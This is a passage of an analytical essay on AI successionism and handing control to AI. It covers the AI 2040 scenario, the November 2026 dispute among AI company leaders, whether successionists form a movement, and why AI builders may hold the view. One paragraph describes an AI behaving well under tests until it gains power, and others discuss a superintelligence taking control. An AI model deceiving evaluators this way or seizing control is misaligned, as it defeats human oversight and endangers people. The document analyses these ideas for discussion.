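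The two governments agree on a deal that each can verify, and they use the extra decade to meet three more conditions: researchers solve alignment, the power that AI brings is widely shared, and people can still reverse what they have done. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it would replace a breakneck race with slower development that outsiders could see (interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox). Even so, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s, so people hand over most of their jobs years before superintelligence arrives.

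Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. It is also more cautious than the fallback Alexander (2026) defends in *Against SURA*, since a world that met the conditions in *AI 2040* would have had ten years to notice mistakes. Alexander supports a slowdown too, and offers the fallback in case governments never agree to one. Under the fallback, AI companies that take alignment seriously would pause for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasted, perhaps six months. They would spend that time on alignment research and release a "hopefully-aligned" superintelligence at the last possible moment.

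He calls this dangerous and defends it only because he thinks losing the race would be worse. But "hopefully aligned" falls far short of "fully aligned", so a superintelligence released this way would not meet his own condition for the "God" version, and it might take control anyway. A person can therefore set sensible conditions for a handover and still support a plan that could lead to one without them.

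### Teslo's objections

Ruxandra Teslo's essay of 11 November 2026 did more than any other essay to bring the idea to a wider audience. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would have agreed to one.

Democracy could survive the more limited versions of this handover. Voters who can dismiss an AI president, or change the law that gives an AI control of the hospitals, still govern themselves in the same sense as people with an independent central bank. If an AI had irrevocable authority, elections might continue, but they would decide only the questions the AI chose to leave to voters.

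Consent is a harder problem. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for companies to replace people with machines, and that nobody would if given the chance. Supporters of AI could reply that nobody voted for tractors or the internet either. People accepted those inventions gradually, by buying them and by electing governments that regulated them, and they could have changed their minds. That kind of consent does not cover a permanent change. Even a unanimous referendum would bind people not yet born, who could never repeal it. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's freedom does not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, and it is even harder to see how one generation could have the right to give up the next generation's freedom.

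Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. Testing its behavior may not settle this, because an AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well until it had it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI is equally likely to be benevolent or pretending. A benevolent AI always passes the test, and a pretender passes 90 percent of the time. Passing then raises the chance that the AI is benevolent from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. More tests would add little if the pretenders that pass one can pass them all.

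The best reply is that researchers can study an AI's internal workings as well as watch its behavior, and the decade in *AI 2040* would give them time to improve their methods. But those methods would have to work on an AI far more capable than they are, and they could not check the result by handing over power and seeing what happened.

Alexander could answer that certainty is too much to ask, because human rulers are risky too. Suppose elected governments are bad a third of the time, while an AI has a 5 percent chance of being bad forever. On average, people would then be badly governed for a third of the future under elections and a twentieth of it under the AI. The AI is the better bet unless its misrule would be more than about seven times as bad, year for year, as a bad government's. It could easily be that much worse, because a bad superintelligence might kill most people, which bad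 governments usually don't do.

Teslo's last objection would apply even if the AI were perfectly benevolent. She has found no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to one another once machines did all the work, and she thinks even our relationships might suffer. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, reports the same feeling about Alexander's "God" as about much smaller things. In one example, a friend prompted an AI for a couple of days and set a world record in a video game he had never run, without doing what usually makes a record worth having. Some people would gladly accept this kind of loss in exchange for an end to disease. They may be right to, but ending disease is a reason to delegate medicine, and people could do that while keeping control of everything else.

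### The dispute of November 2026

According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of people in AI safety who work outside the labs accept some form of handover, and that the share is higher among those in core jobs inside the labs. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her estimate is an impression rather than a survey result. But within two weeks of her essay, the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly arguing about handover.

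OpenAI's Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) reports that he also said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all control over their future. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither man named Anthropic.

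Mills reported in Axios, citing people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The report also cited a company slide from several years ago that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

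As with succession, expecting a handover is different from wanting one. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, calls the expectation a "silent consensus". He told Mills that the view is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but also that "People don't always think it's good." According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Jan Leike denies that such a consensus exists.

Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made faster decisions. According to Castro, Amodei accused Axios of confusing government by AI with letting an AI complete a particular task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wants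 people to automate many such tasks but to keep meaningful human supervision over AI that builds more advanced AI. Axios stood by its report.

His distinction is sound, and it explains most of the remarks that Mills quotes against him. In February 2026, for example, he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. A person can propose delegating a field to AI while opposing government by AI. A passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is harder to explain this way, because he imagines an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. But he offered this economy as one possibility, said that the AIs' judgement could derive from human values, and did not say that their decisions would be final.

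BNN Bloomberg noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders of the company. Mowshowitz looked for contradictions and found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. The nearest exception was the 2023 slide, which he doubts the company ever fully approved. He also thinks Axios was uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write software already lets it make some decisions. On this evidence, Amodei wants AI to do a great deal of humanity's work but has not called for it to rule. Some of his employees may want more, but that claim rests on anonymous sources.

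These companies are rivals, and Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, six days before the article appeared. Altman and Wang gain if the public believes only Anthropic wants to give up control, and Ball works for Altman. Amodei gains if their objections look like marketing. He accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his. He has a point, but it applies equally to Anthropic's products.

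Altman's public position resembles that of his rival Amodei, as Castro points out. In September, Altman warned the United Nations Security Council that AI systems might come to "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", and he called for human control and international oversight.

Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover to AI without being at least as bad. He thinks most AI companies know that a handover is deeply unpopular but have nothing better to offer. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others, so that people stay in control and no misaligned AI becomes strong enough to endanger the world. But Barak says this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and he does not know how to set one. If Mowshowitz is right, companies that say they oppose a handover but keep building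 superintelligence are heading for a handover or something at least as bad.

### If a handover cannot be undone

Once people can no longer reverse a handover, it may no longer differ from succession. In both cases machines are in the lead and humans canntake it back. Whether people lived well, or at all, would depend on the AI's goals. Musk said for years that humans would become "like pet Labradors" beside a superintelligence, and a Labrador lives well only if its owner treats it well. Torres's doubts about coexistence also apply here.

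Others would answer that the purpose of the arrangement still matters a great deal. Suppose the AI discovers that land that feeds ten people could instead power a hundred happier digital minds. An AI that works for humans would leave the land to the people, while a successor that accepted Shiller's argument would gradually replace them. Supporters of handover would also regard human extinction as a failure, whereas a successionist could regard it as an acceptable loss.

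The second answer is right about what each side wants, but it gives people little security. A court can dismiss a guardian who steals from the old woman, but it could not dismiss an AI with irrevocable authority. Only the AI's own values would stop it from behaving like an heir. So someone who opposes succession because they do not want humanity to die out could reasonably accept a permanent handover to an AI they trusted enough. Someone who wants people to keep choosing their own future has almost as much reason to oppose a permanent handover as to oppose succession.

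Alexander's "God" is the version closest to succession, because the AI would arrange the world as it saw fit and choose a direction for both itself and us. The outcome would depend on what "fully aligned" means. An AI aligned with human interests would keep humanity going, but one aligned with whatever is best for all possible beings might find Shiller's argument convincing and replace us.

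## Whether AI successionism is a movement, and whether it is growing

During the public argument in November 2026 over handing control to AI, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the leader of Meta's AI work all said they wanted humans to stay in charge. Many of the people who would prefer machines to take over speak only privately or anonymously, so it is hard to tell whether they form a movement or happen to share an opinion.

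### What counts as a movement

Many people think Pluto should still count as a planet, but they share only that opinion. Most of them have never met or done anything about it. Members of a *subculture* also share meeting places, favourite books and a sense of being different from outsiders. Birdwatchers have all of these, and most of them want little from the rest of society.

In "The Concept of Social Movement" (1992), the sociologist Mario Diani defines a movement more narrowly, as an informal network of people or groups who share a collective identity and are in a political or cultural conflict with opponents. By this definition, a group of like-minded people with no opponents is not a movement, and neither is a single organisation acting alone.

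Charles Tilly's *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004) defines a social movement by what people do in public. They run a sustained campaign that makes demands of those in power, through actions such as petitions, rallies and marches, and they display their worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. British suffragettes did all of this when they marched through London in their tens of thousands, many dressed in white, and went to prison for demanding the vote.

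In 1977 John McCarthy and Mayer Zald defined a social movement much more broadly, as a set of opinions in a population that favour changing some part of society. By that standard successionism has been a movement for as long as a few people have believed in it, but the same is true of almost any shared wish to change society. Diani's and Tilly's tests are more useful here because successionists could fail them.

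### The symposia of 2025

The best-documented successionist gatherings are two symposia that Dan Faggella organised in 2025 on the idea of a worthy successor. About 100 people attended the one in San Francisco in June, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025), a digest of a Wired report. They met in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Tangermann, in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity*, quotes Faggella as saying that the guests included founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most mental tasks.) Faggella was describing his own event, so this is weak evidence of who was there.

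Faggella told Wired that people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but have incentives not to discuss it. Speakers suggested that AI might discover deeper values than humans have found. They also said people should teach machines to pursue "the good", or risk enslaving something that can suffer.

The second symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. To attend, Sigal Samuel, who reported on it for Vox, had to agree to name only the keynote speakers. The guests included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you."

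Faggella's talk drew loud applause, and a couple of dozen people went on to a hotel balcony for drinks. They disagreed about what they wanted. A biologist wanted to let AI work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and he expected only a select group of people to make it through. Others were transhumanists or posthumanists, and not everyone accepted the name "AI successionist".

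Being on a guest list suggests curiosity about successionism but not necessarily support for it. Carson attended and disagreed, and Samuel attended and wrote an article calling for a new humanism to defeat the successionists. A company can be listed because one employee came, even if it has thousands of others. Faggella's remark to Carson suggests that most of the audience agreed with Faggella, but nobody took a vote. The remark is also some evidence that the view is not yet widespread, since Faggella, who organised the event, doubted that the country had another audience like it.

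Anonymous sourcing also makes the movement's size hard to judge. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews researchers at the leading labs off the record, told Qureshi in June 2026 about a man at a conference workshop who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running the show in future. Another influential man told Sun that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to humans next year. Teslo has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Because none of these people is named, readers cannot tell whether the stories describe dozens of people or the same few. There could equally be many more who hold such views but never speak to a journalist.

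David A. Price's 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on "cheerful apocalyptics" names individuals, four of whom appear in Landymore's summary of it. Of these, the technologist Jaron Lanier is a critic, and Larry Page appears only in someone else's memory of a party. The other two, Faggella and Richard Sutton, speak for themselves, but Sutton's statement in the essay is conditional. He says that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK" for us to stop being its most interesting part.

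### How successionists do on the two tests

Successionists have an informal network, as Diani requires, though much of its visible part depends on one man, Faggella. His podcast, *The Trajectory*, has released at least 30 interviews about worthy successors, many of them with academics. Not all of the guests are successionists. Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at Berkeley, used his episode to argue that AI is a "deep fake of intelligence". The number of episodes is therefore a poor guide to how many people agree with Faggella.

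Their shared identity is weaker. *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name "successionism" to Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who fears that the attitude will contribute to human extinction. Successionists have been slow to adopt the name, though other groups, such as the Quakers, have adopted names their opponents gave them. One reader objected to the essay's treatment of Faggella, writing that his interviews question whether humans need to be in charge without assuming that AIs will take over. Another wrote "I disagree with successionism", despite feeling no more attached to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs.

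Diani's remaining requirement is a conflict, and successionists do have opponents. According to Lanier, many AI researchers think that people who favour humans over AI suffer from "a reprehensible mind virus". It is less clear what successionists are fighting for. Faggella told Wired that his symposium was, if anything, advocacy for slowing AI down "to make sure we're going in the right direction". Successionists who would welcome any superintelligent heir have little reason to want that delay, so they disagree with Faggella on the main political question about AI, which is how fast to build it.

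Successionists do much worse on Tilly's test. Faggella's interviews are a sustained effort, but they make no collective demand of any government or company. An invitation-only evening where a journalist may not name most of the guests is very different from a public march. Successionists publish essays and give talks, but as individuals.

Successionists can display some worthiness, since Sutton has a Turing Award and the Academy of Sciences is a respectable institution. They cannot display much unity or large numbers, and their largest reported gathering had about 100 guests. Displaying commitment usually means publicly accepting negative consequences, which guests who ask for anonymity evidently expect and want to avoid.

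Some of the public anger at AI comes much closer to being a movement than successionism does. Sun describes protests and votes against data centres by a coalition that includes labour unions, environmentalists and social conservatives. Its members turn up in person and demand something specific from officials who can grant it.

On this evidence, successionism is a subculture with some of the features of a movement. Samuel also calls it a subculture, but argues that it is becoming highly influential. A group can fail Tilly's test and still matter a great deal, because the test suits people who lack power and have to win over those who have it. Researchers who want to build humanity's successor do not need to petition anyone to build it, because they may already work at a company that is trying. The Mont Pelerin Society, which 39 economists and other intellectuals founded at a private meeting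 in Switzerland in 1947, also held no marches, but its members went on to advise governments on free-market policy.

### What the surveys asked

No published survey of AI researchers appears to have measured how many of them hold successionist views. Several have included related questions, and the results are easy to mistake for such a measurement.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). Many questions asked for forecasts, such as how soon an AI would write a bestselling novel. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the questions were framed, and reports that half of the respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent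 loss of power.

This number doesn't measure approval, since a researcher who dreads extinction and one who welcomes it could both answer 5 percent. Another survey question was how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad outcome. A successionist who welcomes extinction would have had trouble answering it.

The physicist Max Tegmark came closer to asking the right question in a poll of 14,866 people, reported in *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017). Respondents answered questions such as who should be in control if superintelligence arrives, and chose among 12 possible futures from his book *Life 3.0*. In one, "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give us a graceful exit, and we regard them as parents regard a child who has surpassed them. Someone who preferred that future to the others would be a successionist.

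But anyone could take the poll on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group Tegmark co-founded, and people with unusual views about AI had more reason than most to look for it. If 1 percent of the public were successionists, but they were ten times as likely as others to take part, they would make up about 9 percent of respondents. So the poll could not show how common the view was in 2017, let alone how common it is now among people who build AI.

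*My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, the post in which Critch proposed the name, gives a percentage that does seem to measure successionism directly. Critch expects "1-10% of humans" to go along willingly with the dehumanisation of the global economy, by which he means a gradual process in which industries stop serving people, until AI systems have replaced even those who welcomed it. If that share of people alive now were successionists, there would be about 80 million to 800 million of them.

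Critch's figure is his personal forecast of how people will behave as AI takes over the economy, and is not based on a count. It is part of a larger argument in which he puts the chance that all humans will be dead by 2050 at about 85 percent. The figure covers everyone who would tolerate the process, including people who would not call the outcome good. Critch has met people who think humanity is worth sacrificing for a transhumanist future, but that does not show what share of the world's population they make up. In the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader offered a more plausible guess, that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power.

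A proper survey would have to ask whether it would be good for AIs to replace humans even if humans could go on leading, and separate that from whether it will happen. It would also have to account for people who hide their view because they know it is taboo. One method is a *list experiment*, in which half of the sample receives four harmless statements and the other half receives the same four plus the sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.05, then about 5 percent of people agree with it.

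Such an experiment is imprecise. Suppose a survey split 2,778 researchers into two equal groups, and each researcher had a 50 percent chance of agreeing with each harmless statement. The margin of error would be about 7 percentage points in either direction, so an estimate of 5 percent would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Asking the same researchers directly, with a promise of anonymity, would bring the margin below 1 point, but the estimate would be accurate only if they told the truth. If successionists are as rare as most observers think, even a well-designed survey might not measure their numbers reliably.

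### Trying to classify Elon Musk

Without a survey, the obvious alternative is to read what prominent people say and count the successionists among them. Elon Musk shows how badly this can go. He has talked about the subject in public for 12 years, far more than most people in the industry, and the answer changes with the date:

| Date | What Musk said | Successionist, on that evidence alone? |
|---|---|---|
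| August 2014 | He hoped humans were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence | No |
| 2015 | He argued with Larry Page, who favoured digital life | No |
| April 2025 | It increasingly appeared that humanity was such a bootloader | Unclear, since he did not say whether this was good |
| 5 October 2026 | Spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a bootloader | Probably |
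| 20 October 2026 | Humans would be unable to give orders to a superintelligence | No, since this was a prediction |
| 1 December 2026 | He reportedly declined to reduce humans to a bootloader | No |

Page and Musk quarrelled at Musk's birthday party, and most readers know of it through several retellings. Landymore takes the story from Price's essay, which takes it from Tegmark's recollection in *Life 3.0*. Tegmark remembers Page arguing that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and accusing Musk of speciesism for disagreeing. If Tegmark's memory is accurate, the word "desirable" puts Page among the successionists, or very near them, at least that evening, though it doesn't show what he thought should happen to humans.

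Musk's post of 5 October 2026 looked like a change of mind. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he now presented the outcome he had once warned about as a possible success, while still expressing concern about AI safety. Teslo wrote on 11 November that Musk seemed to have accepted succession.

Yet two weeks after the post, Musk gave his biographer Walter Isaacson a more detached view. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said a superintelligence might treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, setting a boundary and otherwise leaving them alone. He wanted developers to make AI curious because he thought a curious AI would find a thriving human civilisation more interesting than a dead universe. This is a plan for keeping humans alive in a world they do not control,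 but he did not say he thought that world would be better than one under human control.

Then, in the first episode of Tablet's podcast "God Coded", Musk reportedly rejected the bootloader description altogether. His reason, according to *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), was about engineering. He argued that civilisation should keep humans as a backup because they have proved that they can survive on Earth, while nobody has yet shown that digital superintelligence is reliable.

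If superintelligence proved reliable, this argument would no longer give Musk a reason to keep humans, but he may have other reasons. Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026) reports that when the host, Liel Leibovitz, asked about AI and the value of human consciousness, Musk suggested that humans may well have been created in the image of God.

A list of successionists drawn up in mid-October 2026 would probably have included Musk, the richest and most famous person on it, but by December there was good reason to remove him. He may have changed his mind repeatedly, or he may have held much the same view throughout, expecting machines to vastly outnumber humans and hoping some humans remain, and expressed it differently depending on his mood. We can't tell which from his statements. Most people in the industry have left a far shorter record, and classifying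 them from a single remark at a party is even less reliable.

### Growth in adherents, attention and influence

People who say successionism is growing may mean that more people believe in it, that more people are talking about it, or that it has more influence on events. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

Nobody can show that the number of adherents is growing, because that would take two comparable counts and nobody has made even one. Observers broadly agree that the number is small. Teslo writes that the position does not seem popular or common. Sun, who calls the people she met "successionist-lite", does not think most people in the AI labs share their view. Lanier says few people hold it, and *Alignment and succession* reports that successionists "still seem few in number". These observers move in overlapping circles and could share blind spots, but most of them are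 alarmed by successionism and had no reason to play it down.

The number of successionists has quite possibly risen because the AI industry has grown enormously since 2015. If 2 percent of AI researchers held the view then and 2 percent hold it now, but there are five times as many researchers, there are also five times as many successionists. Growth of that kind would not mean that a larger share of researchers accepted the view, although it could still mean that more successionists were working on advanced AI.

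Attention has clearly grown. In 1988 Hans Moravec described machines taking our place, but the view had no widely used name until recently. Since June 2025, Wired, the Wall Street Journal, Vox and Arena have all published substantial articles about it or in favour of it, and Musk's post brought the bootloader metaphor to a much larger audience. Some of this coverage repeats the same news. Tangermann and Today's General Counsel both retold Wired's report on a single party, and Landymore retold Price's essay. Much of the attention also comes from critics. Two events and one essay supplied most of the material, so frequent coverage is not good evidence that the view is spreading.

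Lanier says the few people who hold successionist views "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Samuel goes further and argues that successionists are building real political power, pointing to wealthy investors and technology executives who have embraced effective accelerationism. But wanting AI to develop faster is weak evidence of wanting it to succeed humanity, so there are probably fewer powerful successionists than Samuel suggests. Sutton is the most distinguished successionist, and Landymore notes that he neither runs a large technology company nor designs its models.

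To show influence, someone would have to find a decision that went differently because a person involved held the view. Sun argues that safety policy becomes harder to agree on when prominent people in the discussion do not accept that humans should stay in control. This is a plausible way for the view to have influence without anyone deliberately building a successor. Even a handful of such people could slow agreement, but Sun does not name a particular law or safety measure that failed for this reason.

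The clearest effect traced to successionism so far came through an opponent. Teslo writes that Musk first became involved in AI to fight Page's successionism. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, and told Isaacson that he had wanted an open, non-profit alternative to the technology giants. By Musk's account, OpenAI's later move into business set off the fiercest AI arms race in the world. If Teslo is right about Musk's motives, Page's remarks did more to speed up AI by alarming Musk than by persuading anyone, as far as is known.

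## Why the view attracts people who build AI

Richard Sutton, Hans Moravec and Guillaume Verdon all came to welcome artificial successors while working on computers or robots. Successionism may look more common among people who build AI than it is, because journalists look for successionists at AI events. No survey has compared AI researchers with other people. If builders are more drawn to the view, it may be because it eases their consciences, meets a religious need, earns them status or convinces them, and their reasons may differ.

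### Relief from inner conflict

Kulveit's "The Memetics of AI Successionism," published in October 2025, focuses on memes that relieve *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A *meme*, in the original sense, is an idea that passes from person to person and changes along the way. Memes can spread without being true, for instance because they are useful or include an instruction to pass them on. Kulveit argues that people keep recombining old ideas, and that a combination that eases a common discomfort is likely to catch on.

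He finds five sources of discomfort around AI:

1. Most people who make AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could end in disaster, yet almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story.
2. It is sad to think that human work, creativity and choices may soon matter much less.
3. A catastrophe that destroys everything of value is dreadful to think about.
4. People like to be on the winning side, so it is uncomfortable to resist something that looks inevitable.
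5. Centuries of experience have taught people that technology makes life better, and warnings about AI contradict this.

A story that relieved all five would make AI researchers heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future. Successionism offers such a story, in which engineers are helping to create a greater mind, nobody could have prevented it, and the future will be wonderful for some beings, though not necessarily for humans.

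Kulveit describes four existing attitudes that people can draw on to build this story. Contempt for humanity makes our replacement seem less tragic, as when Faggella complains on Twitter about "dumb apes forever". Guilt about the environment can become a feeling that we deserve to be replaced. The other two attitudes raise the successor's standing. People who grew up admiring civil rights campaigners do not want to be on the wrong side of another struggle against prejudice, and people who think of AIs as our children may feel that they should inherit the world. Moravec said he was less alarmed than many because he considered future machines "our progeny".

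Claims of inevitability let people see a defeat as destiny. Finally, the view draws on a worship of strength and speed, which Kulveit traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. His example is Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which adapts a passage by Filippo Marinetti, a founder of Futurism who also helped write the Fascist Manifesto. But Andreessen wants humans to stay in charge, so people can use these ideas without becoming successionists.

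Kulveit expects the view's appeal to grow as human-level AI gets closer and to be strongest among people with social ties to its developers. The first source of discomfort explains much of this. An engineer who takes the risks seriously has to quit, find a justification for staying, or decide that the outcome would not be so bad. A novelist may be sad that machines could outwrite her, but she does not face that choice because she is not building them.

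Most researchers who fear what AI could do seem to find a justification for building it. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Jasmine Sun says she asked researchers at the leading labs why they were building something they thought might put millions out of work or even kill everyone, and whether this felt dissonant. The most common answer was that AI could end disease and make everything cheap. Many also said that somebody else would build it anyway, and some wanted a financial stake in the future. Far fewer preferred a world run by AIs.

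Kulveit can accept this, since he calls successionism one of the less common ways to resolve the conflict. But the need for relief he describes does not explain why anyone would choose successionism over a less disturbing story. An engineer who says she is curing cancer gets to be a hero without having to accept the end of humanity.

One reader of Kulveit's essay doubts that successionists needed relief. The reader thinks most of them never felt the fear or sadness because they have always assumed that progress is good and have never seriously considered the downsides. Moravec's remark that his view of the machines kept him calm fits either account, because we can't tell from it whether he had been alarmed before he adopted that view.

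### Salvation without God

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci compared the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. In both, believers feel trapped in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to take its place and hope to live there forever in glorious new bodies. Samuel makes a related argument on Vox's podcast *The Gray Area*, where she discusses how successionists borrow old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. The critic Adam Kirsch sees radical environmentalists and transhumanists joining in a "revolt against humanity", which he calls "a spiritual development of the first order", according to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*.

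The comparison with salvation suits Kurzweil, who hopes to live in the new world, much better than it suits successionists. A Social Science Research Council account of apocalyptic stories describes the utopia at the end as partly "a reward for the believer", but a successionist who expects humans to die out is working towards a utopia that only others will enjoy. Transcendence is a closer match for successionists. Religious people often want to serve something greater than themselves whether or not they benefit, and someone who thinks humanity exists to create a greater mind can feel the same way.

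The most literal example is Way of the Future, a church founded in 2015 by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had helped develop Google's self-driving cars. He said its purpose was to worship a "Godhead" based on AI. In 2017 he told Wired that he expected something far smarter than humans to take charge of the planet, and that he wanted a peaceful transition. He also wanted it to know who had helped it, and hoped it would treat humans like beloved elders. His reasoning sounds more like sensible precaution than devotion. Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020, gave its money to a civil rights organisation and announced in 2023 that he was reviving it.

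One engineer's church is weak evidence about thousands of other engineers, and a resemblance to religion does not show that religious needs cause the belief. Critics have called Marxism a religion because Marxists also expected a crisis followed by a better world. People who don't build AI also wish for transcendence, and those who do may be unusual only in thinking that they could make a god themselves.

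### Status and provocation

According to Qureshi, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, used for people who want to slow AI down because they fear a catastrophe. Sun says in the interview that most of the valley's political tribes believe technological progress is good, so they think a doomer would have opposed the Industrial Revolution too. She has also noticed a rise in *vice signalling*, in which people try to look daring by advertising something that others disapprove of. The start-up Mechanize promises to automate all human labour, and another, Cluely, tells customers to "Cheat on everything."

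In a culture like this, someone could win admiration by saying that humans should make way for machines. Qureshi suggested to Sun that some of the talk was only posturing and edgy humour. Sun agreed that there was plenty of exaggeration, but said that jokes can change behaviour and let people express things they cannot say openly. Her example was the joke that anyone without a stake in AI will end up in a "permanent underclass". She has met many young workers who took jobs at AI labs partly because they feared this.

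Sun's evidence explains scorn for caution better than it explains successionism. A founder who promises to replace all human labour may only want attention and customers, and replacing labour is not the same as replacing humanity. Sun also says that "doomer" is an insult mainly among start-ups and venture capitalists, and less so at the labs, where many people are doomers. If status were the main cause, successionism should be more common in venture capital than among the researchers who build the most advanced models.

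Mechanize also shows how hard it is to infer a motive from what someone says. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, wrote that our only real choice is whether to hasten the AI revolution or wait for others to start it. Sun uses the company's slogan as an example of vice signalling, and Kulveit quotes its founders as an example of a comforting belief in inevitability, but the founders could also believe what they wrote because they think it is right.

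### People who find the arguments sound

Shapiro, the former successionist, still finds the arguments compelling, especially a classification from Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. In it, simple organisms such as insects depend almost entirely on their genes, humans can also learn, and machines could redesign their hardware as well as their software. Shapiro thinks nothing physical keeps humans ahead of machines. Microscopes already reveal what our eyes cannot see, and he sees no reason machines would always need people to design and maintain them.

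Shapiro's reasons for rejecting the view are also arguments. He suspects that people would use superintelligence to perfect the human form instead of abandoning it. He also argues that a being's superiority does not imply that it must take over the universe, and asks by what standard anyone has judged humanity unworthy. People do not always know why they changed their minds, but his account is what we would expect from someone who was argued into the view and then out of it. He explains Faggella's beliefs differently, saying they seem rooted in misanthropy.

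Persuasion could also explain why the view might be more common among people who build AI. Someone who has watched models improve every few months may easily come to believe that machines will surpass us, while most people never do. But knowing how to train a model does not help anyone decide whether it would be good for machines to replace us.

Kulveit thinks persuasion explains little of the view's appeal. Replying to a reader who thought most people reach such views by reasoning, he said that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find impressive arguments for almost anything. He therefore expects people without much philosophical training to pick the arguments that suit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described. Shiller, a philosopher, endorses a more careful form, so careful reasoning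 can lead to successionism, but he is a single example.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies something different about who should hold the view and what should make them give it up:

| Explanation | Who should hold the view most often | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | People who think AI is dangerous but build it anyway | Leaving the industry |
| Religion | People who long for a cosmic purpose, whatever their job | Finding that purpose elsewhere |
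| Status | People whose friends admire such talk | A change of fashion, or a private conversation |
| Persuasion | People who know the arguments well | A good counterargument |

Safety researchers outside the AI companies know the arguments about risk as well as anyone, but they are not making AI more powerful. If they were successionists about as often as engineers at the companies, relief from guilt would be a poor explanation for the engineers' views.

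Researchers would also have to rule out that successionists choose to build AI because of what they already believe. They could survey the same people when they join a lab and again two years later. If 2 percent hold the view at first and 6 percent hold it later, something about the job has probably changed their minds, although researchers would need a comparison group to rule out a shift in society as a whole. If the figure is 6 percent both times, the lab probably attracted people who already agreed.

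No one has run these tests, but there are some clues. Many successionists will speak only anonymously, so holding the view openly must harm them in some way outside their own circle, which counts against status as the main reason for holding it. Moravec published his view in 1988, when few people expected dangerous AI soon, so he had much less guilt and dread to relieve than an engineer has today. Persuasion seems a better explanation for people like him and Shiller, who worked out their positions at length. Relief is more plausible for an engineer who says in passing that it would be all right if humans did not survive. The lab employee who told Teslo to expect permanent rule by AI also spoke casually, as if it were inevitable, but he did not want it. A belief in inevitability may therefore bring relief without making anyone a successionist.

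### Chatbots as carriers

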